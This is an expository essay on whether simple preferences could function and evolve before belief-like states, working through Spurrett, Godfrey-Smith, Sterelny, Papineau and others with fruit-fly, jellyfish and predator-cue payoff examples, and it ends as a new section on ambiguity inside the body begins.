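# Whether preferences can work, and evolve, without beliefs about the world

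## The question and the concepts it needs

Philosophers usually explain an action as the joint result of a desire and a belief about the world. Both presumably had forerunners in animals much simpler than people, and those forerunners need not have appeared at the same time. Most philosophical work on their evolution has focused on belief. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, the philosopher David Spurrett argues that a simple kind of wanting could have been useful, and could have evolved, before anything like belief existed.

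A thirsty fruit fly makes a good test case. Ji and Zhu (2015), in *A Novel Assay Reveals Hygrotactic Behavior in Drosophila*, dried out fifty flies for eight hours in a dish, then set the dish over a small vial of water. The flies went straight to the spot above the water, gathered there and stuck out their mouthparts to drink, although a nylon net kept them from touching it. They did the same in the dark. Flies that had drunk for ten minutes beforehand didn't do this, nor did flies that were hungry but not thirsty. In a separate test with a tube of moist air and a tube of dry air, dried-out flies headed for the moist air, while well-watered flies avoided it.

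For this to happen, something in the fly must register both the humidity of the air and the state of the fly's own body. The two must also combine, since the same moist air repels a fly that has drunk and attracts one that has not. A belief that there is water under the net does not seem necessary. Even after ten hours of drying, flies more than 12 millimetres from the water did not move towards it, as one would expect of an animal that steers by the moisture it can sense at that moment. *Thirst interneurons that promote water seeking and limit feeding behavior in Drosophila* (Landayan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) mentions that flies do form memories of water rewards, but their behaviour in the dish doesn't seem to require stored information. Whether the fly wants the water is harder to say, and depends a good deal on what wanting is.

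### Belief and desire

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. People can believe something without thinking about it at the time; nearly everyone believes that they have a head, but hardly anyone is thinking about it. A belief is true if the world already is as the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the agent wants it. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this difference to the one between assertions and commands.

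The classic argument that belief cannot produce action by itself comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. A merchant adds up his accounts with another man to learn what he owes, but he does so only because he wants to pay his debt. If he didn't care about the debt, knowing the total would not move him to act. Reasoning about causes and effects directs the impulse to act, but the impulse has to come from somewhere else. This is why Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions".

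Hume argues only that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. Spurrett adds that desire alone isn't enough either, since however much he wants a snack, he won't go to the pantry unless he believes that there are cookies in the jar. If every creature, however simple, needed both belief and desire to act, a desire-like state without beliefs would be useless, and natural selection would not have favored it.

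One common definition of desire goes further and rules out such a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories tie desire to action, and a popular version holds roughly that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this account, the fly cannot want water unless it also has beliefs about how to get some. A cruder version leaves out belief and requires only a disposition to act so as to bring the thing about, but critics object that a woman with a stutter would then count as desiring to stutter. Other theories tie desire to pleasure or to the learning that rewards produce. These involve feelings or representations of the thing wanted that a very simple animal may lack.

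Whether desire preceded belief is therefore a question about simpler states than full desires and beliefs. A proto-desire is a simple motivational state that could have been an evolutionary forerunner of desire. A proto-belief is a stored state that represents how the world is and can guide more than one kind of behaviour. Neither has to be conscious or play a part in reasoning.

### Preference and expected utility

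Spurrett's candidate for a proto-desire is a preference, by which he means an internal state that ranks the available actions by expected payoff, given what the agent now detects about the world and itself. In a dehydrated animal, actions likely to lead to water move up the ranking. If the animal then detects a predator, running or hiding moves above them. The ranking may be incomplete. An animal might have fine-grained preferences among foods yet switch between feeding and resting without ranking them. The ranking also need not be learned, since natural selection could in principle have set the values in advance.

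Many economists would think first of a different sense of the word. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed him. On Samuelson's approach, an animal that regularly takes water over food prefers water, whatever goes on inside it. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) counts this as a preference only if a state in the animal carries the value of an action and helps to determine which action it performs.

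Two of his examples fail this test. A car's air bag inflates when a sensor registers a sudden deceleration, but the signal does not encode a value, and nothing compares it with the value of doing something else. Similarly, a sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other slugs. While laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't eat them. One process shuts off another without anything in the slug giving that meal a low value, though an observer might say that the slug prefers not to eat its young.

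The fruit fly is hard to classify. Landayan and colleagues found that thirsty flies choose water over food, that hungry flies choose food over water, and that flies find water faster the longer they have gone without it. A ranking that shifts with need would produce this pattern. But they also identified a pair of neurons in the fly's brain that promotes water seeking and inhibits feeding, which looks at least as much like the slug's arrangement as like a comparison of values. Choices between water and food are consistent with both. Better evidence of a comparison would be a graded trade-off, such as a mildly thirsty fly putting off drinking only when the food is rich enough.

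Preferences also differ from desires in the ordinary sense because preferences are sub-personal, which means that they belong to the machinery that selects actions and need not be available to the animal as a whole. People can usually report that they are thirsty and give thirst as a reason for getting up. A preference can influence what an animal does even if the animal can't report it or give it as a reason.

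A preference also doesn't have to represent a goal. An animal's nervous system can rank "move up the moisture gradient" above "stay here" without representing drinking, or a healthy water balance, as a goal. A biologist watching the animal may easily identify the goal even though the animal doesn't represent it.

"Expected payoff" has a precise sense here. The expected utility of an action is its payoff averaged over its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that a dry fly has an even chance of finding water by following the moisture, that water is now worth 10 to it, and that the trip costs 1. Staying put gives it a nine-in-ten chance of a meal worth 3. The numbers are invented, but the sums go like this:

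Follow the moisture: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) − 1 = 4

Stay and feed: (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 0) = 2.7

Following the moisture ranks higher. Once the fly has drunk, more water might be worth only 1 to it. The first line would then come to −0.5, and feeding would rank higher.

Spurrett concludes that for preferences to work well, these numbers must be on a scale more abstract than any particular cost or benefit. The scale serves as a common currency for comparing, for example, a drink with a risk of being eaten. Economists call it utility. Calories can't be the unit, because sometimes the animal is short of water, time or safety instead.

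The ranking uses only the totals, 4 and 2.7. An animal could have something that works like those totals without having the 0.5 or the 10 that went into them, because past selection or past reward had already adjusted the totals to fit. A separate estimate that there is an even chance of water nearby would look a good deal like a belief, but a tendency to value one action more than another, given the animal's condition and the moisture in the air, looks much less like one.

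### Detecting, storing and modelling

Even a bare ranking has to respond to something, so preferences without beliefs are possible only if some responses to the surroundings don't count as beliefs. The argument therefore depends on distinguishing those responses from beliefs.

Discrimination is the least demanding of them. The animal responds differently to different present inputs, and need not store anything about the world to do so. The fly's reaction to moist air is an example. *Ionotropic Receptor-dependent moist and dry cells control hygrosensation in Drosophila* reports experiments on dried-out flies with mutations in two receptor genes, one for sensing moist air and one for dry air. Flies with either gene intact still sought moisture, but flies that lacked both did not, so nothing else in the fly made up for the missing signal.

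A stored representation outlasts what caused it, as in an example Spurrett takes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Reed-warblers sometimes find a cuckoo's egg in their nest, often one that closely resembles their own, and a warbler is more likely to throw out an egg if it has recently seen cuckoos nearby. The cuckoo may be long gone when the bird inspects the nest, so the bird must have kept some trace of it. Whether that trace amounts to a proto-belief depends on what else it can do. If its only effect is to make egg-throwing more likely, it is a memory with a single use. If the bird could also use it to decide where to nest or how long to stay away, it would be much closer to what Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks the world but whose function is not to control one particular behaviour.

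A world model is more demanding still. It is stored information about which states follow from which earlier states and actions, and an animal can use it to work out consequences in advance. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes an animal that sees the wind move a branch and fruit fall, and realises that it could move the branch itself. A creature that learns only from its own rewards would first have to shake a branch by accident. One that can try out actions "offline", as he puts it, could compare shaking this branch with climbing that one before doing either. The warbler's memory of a cuckoo doesn't let it do this, because a record that cuckoos are around does not by itself include what would follow from any action.

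### Which came first, and how strong a claim

Most of this work builds on the environmental complexity thesis, introduced by Godfrey-Smith (1996) in *Naturalism and teleology*, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. Complexity here means variety that matters to the organism. The thesis leaves open which cognitive capacity first had benefits that outweighed its drawbacks.

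Belief-like states might have come first, desire-like states might have come first, or the two might have developed together, perhaps out of a single ancestral state that did both jobs, as Ruth Millikan's work suggests. Belief and desire now depend on each other, but this doesn't show that they originated together. Spurrett points out that an inventor patented a process for storing food in tin cans more than four decades before anyone patented a general-purpose tin opener, and canned food was evidently useful in the meantime.

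Godfrey-Smith thinks the belief-first order is the least promising, because information about the world doesn't help an animal until it affects what the animal does. This is an evolutionary version of Hume's point, and it has some force. But the link between information and behaviour need not be a preference. Godfrey-Smith imagines an animal that cannot tell good outcomes from bad but can still learn that one event predicts another. If it has already evolved the right response to food, and it learns that a certain smell comes before food, it can benefit by responding when it detects the smell. He doubts that the reverse is possible without qualification, because the consequences of an animal's actions are facts, and an animal sensitive to them is therefore sensitive to some facts.

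The distribution of learning among living animals gives this some support. In the survey that Godfrey-Smith relies on, every kind of animal known to learn from the consequences of its own actions can also learn which events predict which. Many others, including the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with its 302 neurons, are known to do only the latter. He cautions that a missing report may only mean that nobody ran the right experiment. In any case, the order in which learning abilities evolved does not establish the order in which beliefs and preferences did. A learned link between a smell and food is not yet a proto-belief if all it does is trigger one fixed response, and a preference that selection has set in advance needs no learning.

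Four claims are easy to confuse, and they need very different evidence. The first is that preferences can function without beliefs. A single working system would establish this, even an artificial one, and Spurrett's main argument draws on learning programs from computer science. The second is that natural selection could favour preferences in a creature without beliefs. For that, the benefits must outweigh the burden of building and running the machinery, and the machinery must be able to evolve from what the creature's ancestors already had. The third is that preferences did in fact evolve before beliefs, which would take evidence about which lineages had which capacities, and when. The fourth and strongest is that preferences had to evolve first. Defending it requires ruling out every other route, including Godfrey-Smith's reward-blind learner.

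Spurrett defends the first two. He offers a "how possibly" account of the past, a scenario that is coherent and fits what biologists know about nervous systems and their evolution. He says explicitly that this is considerably weaker than showing that preferences did come first, let alone that they had to. Evidence that stored representations evolved before preferences would count against the scenario as history, but not against the claim that preferences can work, and be worth having, without such representations.

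## Why tracking the world can pay: Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny on belief-like states

The case for belief-like states starts from a more general question about when information is worth using. In *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), a chapter of his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, Godfrey-Smith describes an organism whose environment can be in any of several states. The right choice depends on the state, which the organism can't know for certain. It can detect only what reaches its body, such as a sound or a gust of air, and these cues are imperfectly correlated with danger or food. Sometimes the organism does best to act on such a cue, and sometimes to ignore it and always do the same thing.

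The environmental complexity thesis depends on the difference between environments where tracking helps an animal and those where it doesn't. An animal gains nothing by tracking an environment that never varies, or that varies only in ways that don't affect which act is best. It also gains nothing if the variation matters but it can't detect any cues to it. Even when the variation matters and the cues are good enough, cognition helps only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Cues can also stop being good enough. Spurrett mentions moths, many of which fly into candle flames because this new kind of light triggers a response that used to serve them well.

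### When a cue is worth following

A small example makes "good enough" more exact. Suppose that danger is present with probability p. Fleeing gains the animal B if the danger is real and costs it C if it isn't, and staying put counts as 0. The animal can detect a cue, perhaps a rustle in the grass. It hears the rustle in a fraction h of the dangerous moments (the hit rate) and in a fraction f of the safe ones (the false-alarm rate). On average, three simple policies earn the following:

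Never flee: 0

Always flee: pB − (1 − p)C

Flee only at the cue: phB − (1 − p)fC

Suppose the probability of danger is p = 0.2, and let B = 10, C = 2, h = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Always fleeing then yields 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, and fleeing only at the cue yields 1.6 − 0.32 = 1.28. The animal that follows the cue misses one danger in five, but it avoids enough needless flights to come out 0.88 ahead.

This advantage is easy to destroy. With a cue only slightly better than chance (h = 0.55, f = 0.45), listening earns 0.38, a little less than always fleeing. With the original cue, listening is the best of the three policies only if danger is present between about 5% and 44% of the time. If danger is rarer than that, the animal should never flee, and if it is more common, the animal should always flee. In general, the cue is worth following when

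(1 − h)/(1 − f) < (1 − p)C/(pB) < h/f

The middle term compares the total loss from needless flight in an animal that always flees with the total loss from missed dangers in an animal that never flees. In the original example it is 0.8, which is between 0.25 and 4.

B and C help determine which policy is best, but the animal doesn't have to represent either of them. If animals that flee at a faint rustle leave more offspring than animals that wait for a loud one, faint rustles will come to trigger flight. An observer could say that the animal behaves as if it had weighed the risk of being eaten against the effort of running, although many generations of selection, rather than any weighing by the animal, produced the behavior. This isn't a preference in Spurrett's sense, because the animal has no state that represents the value of fleeing and competes with states representing the value of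 other things.

The example keeps the simplifying assumptions of *Adaptive plasticity* that the organism cannot change how reliable its cue is and that only wrong decisions reduce its payoff. In the next chapter, *The signal detection model* (1996), Godfrey-Smith drops both assumptions. He subtracts from the payoff an amount for the machinery that makes flexible behaviour possible, which in the example would have to be less than 0.88 for flexibility to be worthwhile. He also uses signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to decisions about uncertain signals, to model organisms that shape how reliable their cues are.

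One way to shape a cue is to change how strong a signal must be before the animal responds. With a lower threshold, the animal responds to more of the dangers but also has more false alarms. Suppose a jumpier animal with the same ears flees in 96% of dangerous moments and 55% of safe ones. The table shows how it would do in the original example and in one where the predator is much deadlier, so escaping is worth 40 instead of 10.

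| Policy | Payoff if B = 10 | Payoff if B = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 0 |
| Always flee | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Flee at the cue, ordinary threshold (h = 0.8, f = 0.2) | 1.28 | 6.08 |
| Flee at the cue, low threshold (h = 0.96, f = 0.55) | 1.04 | 6.8 |

With the deadlier predator, listening at the ordinary threshold is worse than not listening. Listening at the low threshold is better than either, even though an animal that does so makes the wrong choice nearly half the time, compared with a fifth of the time at the ordinary threshold. An animal that is right more often can therefore be less fit, depending on which mistakes it makes.

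### Senses and biases that evolve together

A new sense organ is unlikely to work well at first, so it isn't obvious how animals came to use cues. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, built a model to find out. Their running example is the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which swims away rapidly when it senses a predator's touch. A false alarm burns a lot of energy, while failing to detect a predator may be fatal. Some other jellyfish cannot detect predators.

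The model begins with a population that ignores information and protects itself all the time, like a jellyfish that always swims briskly. Poisonous animals do something similar, since they have to make poison even when no predator is around. A mutant then appears that can feel touches and flees if a touch is stronger than its threshold. The strength of a touch follows a bell curve centered on 0 when there is no predator and on a higher value, y, when there is one. A larger y helps the animal tell the two situations apart, but its senses then use more resources. Both y and the threshold can evolve, whereas earlier models usually held the reliability of the cue fixed.

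The mutants spread if the energy they save by not fleeing needlessly outweighs their losses from missed predators and from maintaining their senses. This comparison gave 0.88 in the example above. Turner and colleagues also define environmental complexity exactly, and their measure equals the middle term of the inequality. It is close to 1 when the two kinds of mistake do about equal harm overall, and close to 0 when missed predators do far more harm. The closer it is to 1, the wider the range of senses and thresholds that allow a mutant to spread, as we would expect from Godfrey-Smith's thesis.

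In nature, though, one kind of mistake is nearly always worse than the other. If the difference is moderate, the mutants can still spread, but only if their thresholds favour the less harmful mistake. Where predators are dangerous, a jellyfish with poor senses can succeed if it flees readily, but one that drifts too often will lose out to relatives that always flee. The way an animal turns a cue into behaviour therefore has to compensate for poor senses from the start. This makes the origin of cue use seem less difficult, since the first mutants don't need a good sense organ, although they do need a suitable threshold.

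The model also helps to explain why animals with excellent senses often seem to disregard them. According to Turner and colleagues, the best investment in the senses grows with the combined harm from the two kinds of mistake, while the best bias depends on the difference in harm between them. A deadlier predator increases both the combined harm and the difference, so selection favours sharper senses, which reduce mistakes of every kind, together with a stronger tendency to flee whatever the senses detect. The herbivores of the African savanna, for example, have keen senses, yet species differ in their readiness to flee according to their vulnerability. Mosquitoes that specialise in biting humans detect human odour well and have a strong tendency to attack when they smell it. Frequent false alarms are therefore weak evidence that an animal has poor information.

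Deadlier predators can promote cognition or eliminate it, depending on how well the animals already control their mistakes. In one example from the model, complexity falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations whose senses and thresholds have evolved far enough go on to develop better senses, while the others lose the ability to use the cue and return to fleeing all the time.

These results support Godfrey-Smith's argument, but they concern something much simpler than belief. Turner and colleagues count any acquisition, storage, retrieval or processing of information as cognition, so a sea sponge qualifies if it detects the current and releases its waste when the flow is strong. The jellyfish in the model doesn't store information or learn. It has only one decision to make, which neither hunger nor tiredness affects. The model can show why responding to a cue is beneficial, but it doesn't include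 conflicts between needs, which Spurrett thinks animals require preferences to handle.

### Sterelny's steps from detection to belief

Godfrey-Smith was also interested in richer states. Spurrett says the relevant parts of the 1996 book are mostly about true beliefs as a "fuel for success", and quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that "the bulk" of it explains the content of belief-like states rather than desire-like ones. Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) has a similar emphasis, with three chapters mostly on belief-like states followed by one on preferences.

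Sterelny's title points to something Godfrey-Smith's model of flexible behaviour left out. Bedau (1996) objected in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* that the model treats the environment as permanently fixed and has each organism face it alone. In the example above, this means h and f never change. But a predator that learns to move without rustling lowers h, and an animal that benefits from scaring others away from their food could raise f.

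Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, describes the steps by which Sterelny thinks belief-like states could have developed in such a world. They begin with a detection system, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a toad striking at a cockroach pushes air ahead of it. Sensitive hairs on the cockroach detect the gust, and the cockroach runs. It needs no further information about toads. Spurrett doubts that any real animal has a detection system quite this simple, but considers it a useful idealisation.

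A detection system takes few resources, and it works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where the things that matter to an animal correspond simply and reliably to cues it can detect. Many environments are translucent, meaning that the same cue may come from things that matter in quite different ways, or that things that matter in the same way may produce different cues. An environment is hostile when other organisms cause these mismatches for their own benefit. Some predators copy the flashes fireflies use to find mates and eat the fireflies that come, and certain beetles live off ants by imitating their chemical signals and begging gestures.

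An animal can deal with such an environment by using more than one cue, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. The reed-warbler, for example, responds to an egg's size, colour and shape, to when it appeared, and to recent sightings of cuckoos. Cuckoos can evolve eggs of the right colour fairly easily, but getting everything right at once is much harder. All this tracking still serves a single behaviour, as the cockroach's does.

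Response breadth means that what an animal registers can lead to more than one behaviour. In Sterelny's example, a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on the circumstances. Robust tracking and response breadth together make a decoupled representation, as when the monkey can recognise the eagle from various cues and respond in any of several ways. Such a representation is belief-like because people's beliefs work in much the same way. A belief that it is raining can lead someone to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or put off the laundry.

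Sterelny predicts only that selection will favour these steps where finer control does an animal more good than harm, and where variations that would provide that control are available. He doesn't claim that every lineage must go through them.

It is hard to tell how many things the monkey recognises. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, discusses an objection that Sterelny mentions in a footnote and credits to Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith. The monkey might register "eagle far away", "eagle in the middle distance" and "eagle about to strike" as three separate conditions, each with its own fixed response. It would then have three detectors instead of one decoupled representation, and the two could look the same from the outside. Sterelny replies that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau thinks this reply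 is fair, but he would rather define belief-like states by how they combine with different motivations.

The reply works only if the monkey has a representation of an eagle as such. We could test this by teaching the monkey something new about eagles at one distance, for example that a particular eagle is tame, and seeing whether its behaviour also changes at other distances. If it has three independent detectors, it would have to learn this separately for each one.

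### Accuracy and its uses

Separating what an animal registers from what it does should also affect how reliable its senses need to be. A jumpy animal can tolerate many false alarms because they lead only to a wasted run. If the same state also influenced where the animal nested and whom it warned, an error that did little harm in one use might do serious harm in another, and no single bias would suit every use. Sterelny conjectured that selection can therefore favour an error-prone mechanism whose errors do little harm, as long as the mechanism drives only one type of behaviour, but will favour more reliable mechanisms where decoupled representations are evolving.

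Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tested both parts of this with simple models. He first compared two mechanisms that each trigger a fixed response to predators. The first has a false-alarm rate of 5% and misses 10% of predators, while the second has a false-alarm rate of 10% and misses 5%. In his example, the animal's payoff is 1 for a correct response, 0.5 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a missed predator. If predators are present half the time, the second mechanism does better, by 0.953 to 0.943. If they are present only 1% of the time, the first does better, by 0.974 to 0.950, although the payoffs for each outcome are unchanged. Which mechanism selection favours therefore depends on how common predators are, as well as on the relative harm of the two errors. Autzen says that Sterelny's claim, in its full generality, commits the base-rate fallacy.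 The claim is correct if danger and safety are equally likely. It could also be repaired by counting the frequency of predators as part of the harm, though Autzen finds this unnatural.

Sterelny's conjecture about decoupled representations does better. In Autzen's second model, an animal's behavior depends both on what it has registered and on other information it has. If it is more likely to avoid a predator after registering one than otherwise, then missing fewer predators always increases its fitness. Godfrey-Smith measures reliability separately for false alarms and misses and gives no rule for combining them, so Autzen calls one mechanism more reliable than another only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other. Neither of the two mechanisms just described is more reliable than the other by this definition.

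Accuracy also helps an animal only if what it registers affects what it does. If an animal were equally likely to do anything after registering a predator, a perfect record of predators would be no more useful to it than a terrible one. No one thinks real animals are like this, but in Autzen's model, the advantage of a more reliable mechanism shrinks as the link between registering something and responding to it loosens. Decoupling makes representations more versatile but weakens the pressure to make them accurate, unless something else ensures that the animal responds appropriately.

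In the cockroach, selection has already built the value of running into the connection between the gust and the legs. Selection can't do the same for a state that may lead to hiding, fighting or watching, because the state's usefulness depends on which of these the animal needs to do at the time. Something else has to help select the action. Preferences seem suited to that job, although in Autzen's model additional information about the world does it. Sterelny himself thinks that most animals can manage with drives such as thirst.

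### How common are decoupled representations?

Sterelny suspected that decoupled representations might be rare. Papineau reports that, despite the example of the monkey and the eagle, Sterelny conjectured that genuine ones may not have appeared until great apes began to track each other's mental states. By contrast, Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is found throughout the multicellular animals. He also argues that Sterelny's definition fails to capture what makes a representation belief-like, though he thinks some of the key ideas are along the right lines and suggests how to modify and expand them.

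The thirsty fly shows how easily a simple animal can come close to meeting Sterelny's definition. The fly responds to moist air in opposite ways before and after drinking. Sterelny calls decoupled representation "nothing but very broad-banded response", and if breadth of response is what counts, the fly's registering of moisture is at least partly decoupled. But it isn't a proto-belief, because the fly need not store anything about the world.

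The disagreement matters for whether preferences could have come first. If decoupled representations are as old as nervous systems and are also proto-beliefs, there may never have been a time when animals had preferences without proto-beliefs. Christensen accepts only the first condition, so his position doesn't support this conclusion. If decoupling isn't enough for a belief-like state, widespread decoupling doesn't show that belief-like states are widespread. One would have to look for states that animals store and then use for several purposes, and those could well be less common.

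In a thesis, Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against Christensen and against Akins and Pollon, who argue that detection systems leave a great deal of even the most basic behaviour unexplained. Walmsley maintains that neither criticism calls for a major revision. He does concede that Sterelny gives few details of how simple control gradually becomes complex control, that controlling behaviour often involves continuous coordination, and that input and output are sometimes hard to separate. He adds an account of this coordination to the theory. These are substantial amendments to a theory that began with one cue triggering one response, but they leave its main argument intact. Tracking the world flexibly can still benefit an organism, even if the distinction between a detector and a decoupled representation is a matter of degree.

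### Complexity inside the animal

In 2017 Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos raised a related challenge in *The animal sensorimotor organization*. They argued that the environmental complexity thesis doesn't sufficiently explain the origins of animal cognition, because it puts too much weight on variety in the environment. Spurrett describes Keijzer's alternative, the skin brain thesis. A body that moves by contracting its tissues has to coordinate the contractions, whatever is going on outside it. Early nervous systems might have evolved to do this, even in animals with no senses directed at the outside world.

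The fossil record is consistent with this. Godfrey-Smith notes that animals probably had nervous systems before the Ediacaran period (about 635 to 540 million years ago). Yet the known fossils from that period have no legs, claws, shells or sophisticated eyes, and the animals' behaviour seems to have been very simple. They may have interacted comparatively little with the world around them. He adds that this is less likely if they could already learn which events predict which, since that ability has little use unless outside events and their timing matter. The ability is so widespread today that it could be some 600 million years old, but it may also have evolved several times, and more recently.

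In *Complexity revisited* (2017), Godfrey-Smith answered Keijzer and Arnellos along with two other papers that applied his thesis. The first, Pamela Lyon's *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017), proposes using the thesis to identify, from their genomes and signalling systems, bacteria likely to behave in complex ways. The second, Grove (2017), applies it to human evolution and argues that flexible behaviour is a fundamental part of how slowly reproducing species adapt to varied environments. Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis but thought he had been wrong to tie it to externalism, which explains features of organisms by features of their surroundings.

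Once defending the thesis no longer requires taking that side, there is less reason to choose between the thesis and Keijzer's proposal. Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer had already worked together, with Gáspár Jékely, on a survey of how early nervous systems might have evolved. Spurrett treats the two views as differing in emphasis and offers a broader version of the thesis, on which cognition lets an agent coordinate its capacities, sometimes with each other and sometimes with its surroundings. An animal with many muscles, several needs and one mouth can therefore face a complex problem even in a simple environment.

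## Whether drives make preferences unnecessary: Sterelny and his critics

Sterelny (2001) accepts that an animal's environment can be complicated enough to make belief-like states worth having, but he doubts that the animal's needs are complicated in the same way. In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, he warns against treating belief and preference as "a package deal". An animal could represent its surroundings in a belief-like way while being motivated only by a hierarchy of drives. A drive is a state, such as thirst, that signals a bodily need and pushes the animal towards behaviour that meets it. If drives are enough, explaining why beliefs evolved doesn't explain why preferences did, so Sterelny asks, "what use is a utility function?"

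He suggested some answers in those essays, which he called speculative answers. According to a review by Sneddon (2001), Sterelny argued that an animal with many ways of responding to a situation needs some way of deciding among them, and that representations of its own needs and motives result from this pressure. In *Thought in a Hostile World*, two years later, he argued that most animals can decide without such representations.

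### Why drives might be enough

Many of the signals an animal receives from outside are misleading because some other organism benefits from the mistake. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett describes Sterelny's argument that signals inside the body should not be misleading in this way, because all the body's parts depend on the same animal's survival and reproduction. The kidneys would not benefit from an exaggerated signal of water shortage, for example, and every part of the body benefits if the signal is accurate.

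Selection also has something to start from, because a shortage of water has physiological side effects, and a mechanism that responds to one of them can serve as a crude thirst signal. Over many generations, the signal should become less noisy and the mechanism better at detecting it. The inside of the body should therefore become transparent in Sterelny's sense, with simple and reliable cues to what the animal needs. Unlike a reed-warbler inspecting an egg, a thirsty animal doesn't have to piece together evidence to find out that it needs water.

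An animal can be thirsty, hungry and frightened at once. Sterelny proposes that a "built-in motivational hierarchy" determines which drive it acts on. If fear outranks thirst and thirst outranks hunger, a frightened animal flees, a thirsty one drinks unless it is frightened, and a hungry one eats unless it is frightened or thirsty. He cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in the early 1990s that intelligent systems could consist of layers of simple controllers, some of which override others. Natural selection has already set the ranking, so nothing in such a system has to represent how much water is worth or what will happen if the animal drinks.

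Drives can explain much behaviour that seems to require something more sophisticated. The psychologist Tony Dickinson took some of his experiments on rats as evidence that rats reason about the effects of their actions. Papineau notes that Sterelny could explain the same results by supposing that rats have fairly fine-grained drives, and learned responses that depend on which drives are active. Papineau thinks this is quite right, though he disagrees with Sterelny about much else here. So anyone who thinks that animals need preferences has to say what preferences would add to a well-designed set of drives.

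Sterelny, however, uses "preference" to mean more than a state that ranks actions. He means "motivation based on representations of the external world", which an agent can use in means-end reasoning, that is, to work out how to bring about a goal. He thinks the clearest cases are in games such as chess and bridge. Keeping track of how valuable things are, even as their values change, isn't enough. Sterelny's preferences are represented goals, whereas a preference in Spurrett's sense need not represent a goal.

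Sterelny does think that represented goals have advantages over drives. They let an animal act without the immediate reward of a feeling, and choose more efficiently when it has many possible behaviours. They also let it manage with fewer motivational states, settle conflicts without simply giving control to the strongest motive, and adjust when its needs change, even to needs that its ancestors never had. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post about this part of the book, mentions his example of social status in primates. The situations that raise an animal's status have no sights or sounds in common, so a drive would have no simple cue to respond to.

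Sterelny thinks few animals have taken this step. In *Important Sources* (2013), a set of notes on the book, Spurrett reads him as undecided about rats but sure about primates. Sterelny thinks the change from drives to represented goals is probably incomplete even in people. He doubts that the preferences people attribute to one another correspond even roughly to the states that control what they do.

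### Papineau's replies

Papineau agrees that apes, and people especially, want a wider and more interesting range of things than seagulls do. But he thinks this is a difference of degree, and he goes through four features that are supposed to set preferences apart from drives.

One proposed difference between drives and preferences is that preferences don't depend on immediate feelings. Drinking when thirsty is rewarding at once, whereas a desire to reread *Middlemarch* seems to have less to do with sensation. Papineau replies that such desires may also need feelings to move anyone to act. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient "Elliott", who had lost the ability to react emotionally to real or imagined situations and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without reaching a decision. This is good evidence that human preferences depend on feelings, but some of the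 difference remains, because a person can't feel pleasure at the thought of a novel without being able to think of it, and thirst requires no such ability.

Another proposed difference is that preferences aim at changes in the outside world, such as a new roof, while drives only regulate the body. Papineau's counterexample is the male sex drive. Hormones may turn it on and off, but its aim is to fertilise eggs, which is a change outside the male's body. In temperature regulation, the aim is the same as the condition that turns the mechanism off, so it is easy to overlook that the two can differ. The sex drive example shows that a drive can have an external aim in the sense that selection favoured it for its external effects. Sterelny could still answer that the animal doesn't represent the aim.

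Papineau is more convincing about the ability to acquire new wants. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, it comes to value passing the landmark. Experimenters can tell because the landmark then reinforces other behaviour even when no food follows, though this effect fades if food keeps failing to appear. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement, and it is widespread among birds and mammals. It lets an animal come to value anything it can recognise, without means-end reasoning. It also suggests an answer to the example of social status. An animal that can't recognise a rise in status can't learn to value one, but it lacks a way of representing status, not a new kind of motivation. Papineau similarly concludes that people can learn to value more things because they can represent more things.

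The last feature is the ability to act on several motives at once. Mating chimpanzees sometimes suppress their copulation cries, apparently to avoid detection, and sparrows recruit companions before feeding at a risky-looking site. Sterelny thinks drives are winner-take-all, so the strongest determines the action and the others make no difference. *Drives and Preferences* finds "an air of stipulation" in this, and Papineau sees no reason to believe it either. An animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time need not choose between them, and if the two motives call for incompatible behaviour, one has to win anyway.

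That last step is too quick. An animal can perform only one of several incompatible actions, but more than one motive can influence which one it performs. Suppose an animal must choose one of three places to go. One has the most water, another has the most food, and the third has nearly as much of each. If only its strongest drive counts, the animal will never choose the third, even though the third may be the best. Drives that take turns therefore do differ from motives that combine, although it doesn't follow that only apes or their relatives can combine motives.

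### Ambiguity inside the body

Spurrett attacks Sterelny's argument more directly. He accepts that the parts of a body mostly have the same interests, but argues that cues can be ambiguous even without deception, and that the inside of a body is often translucent in Sterelny's sense.

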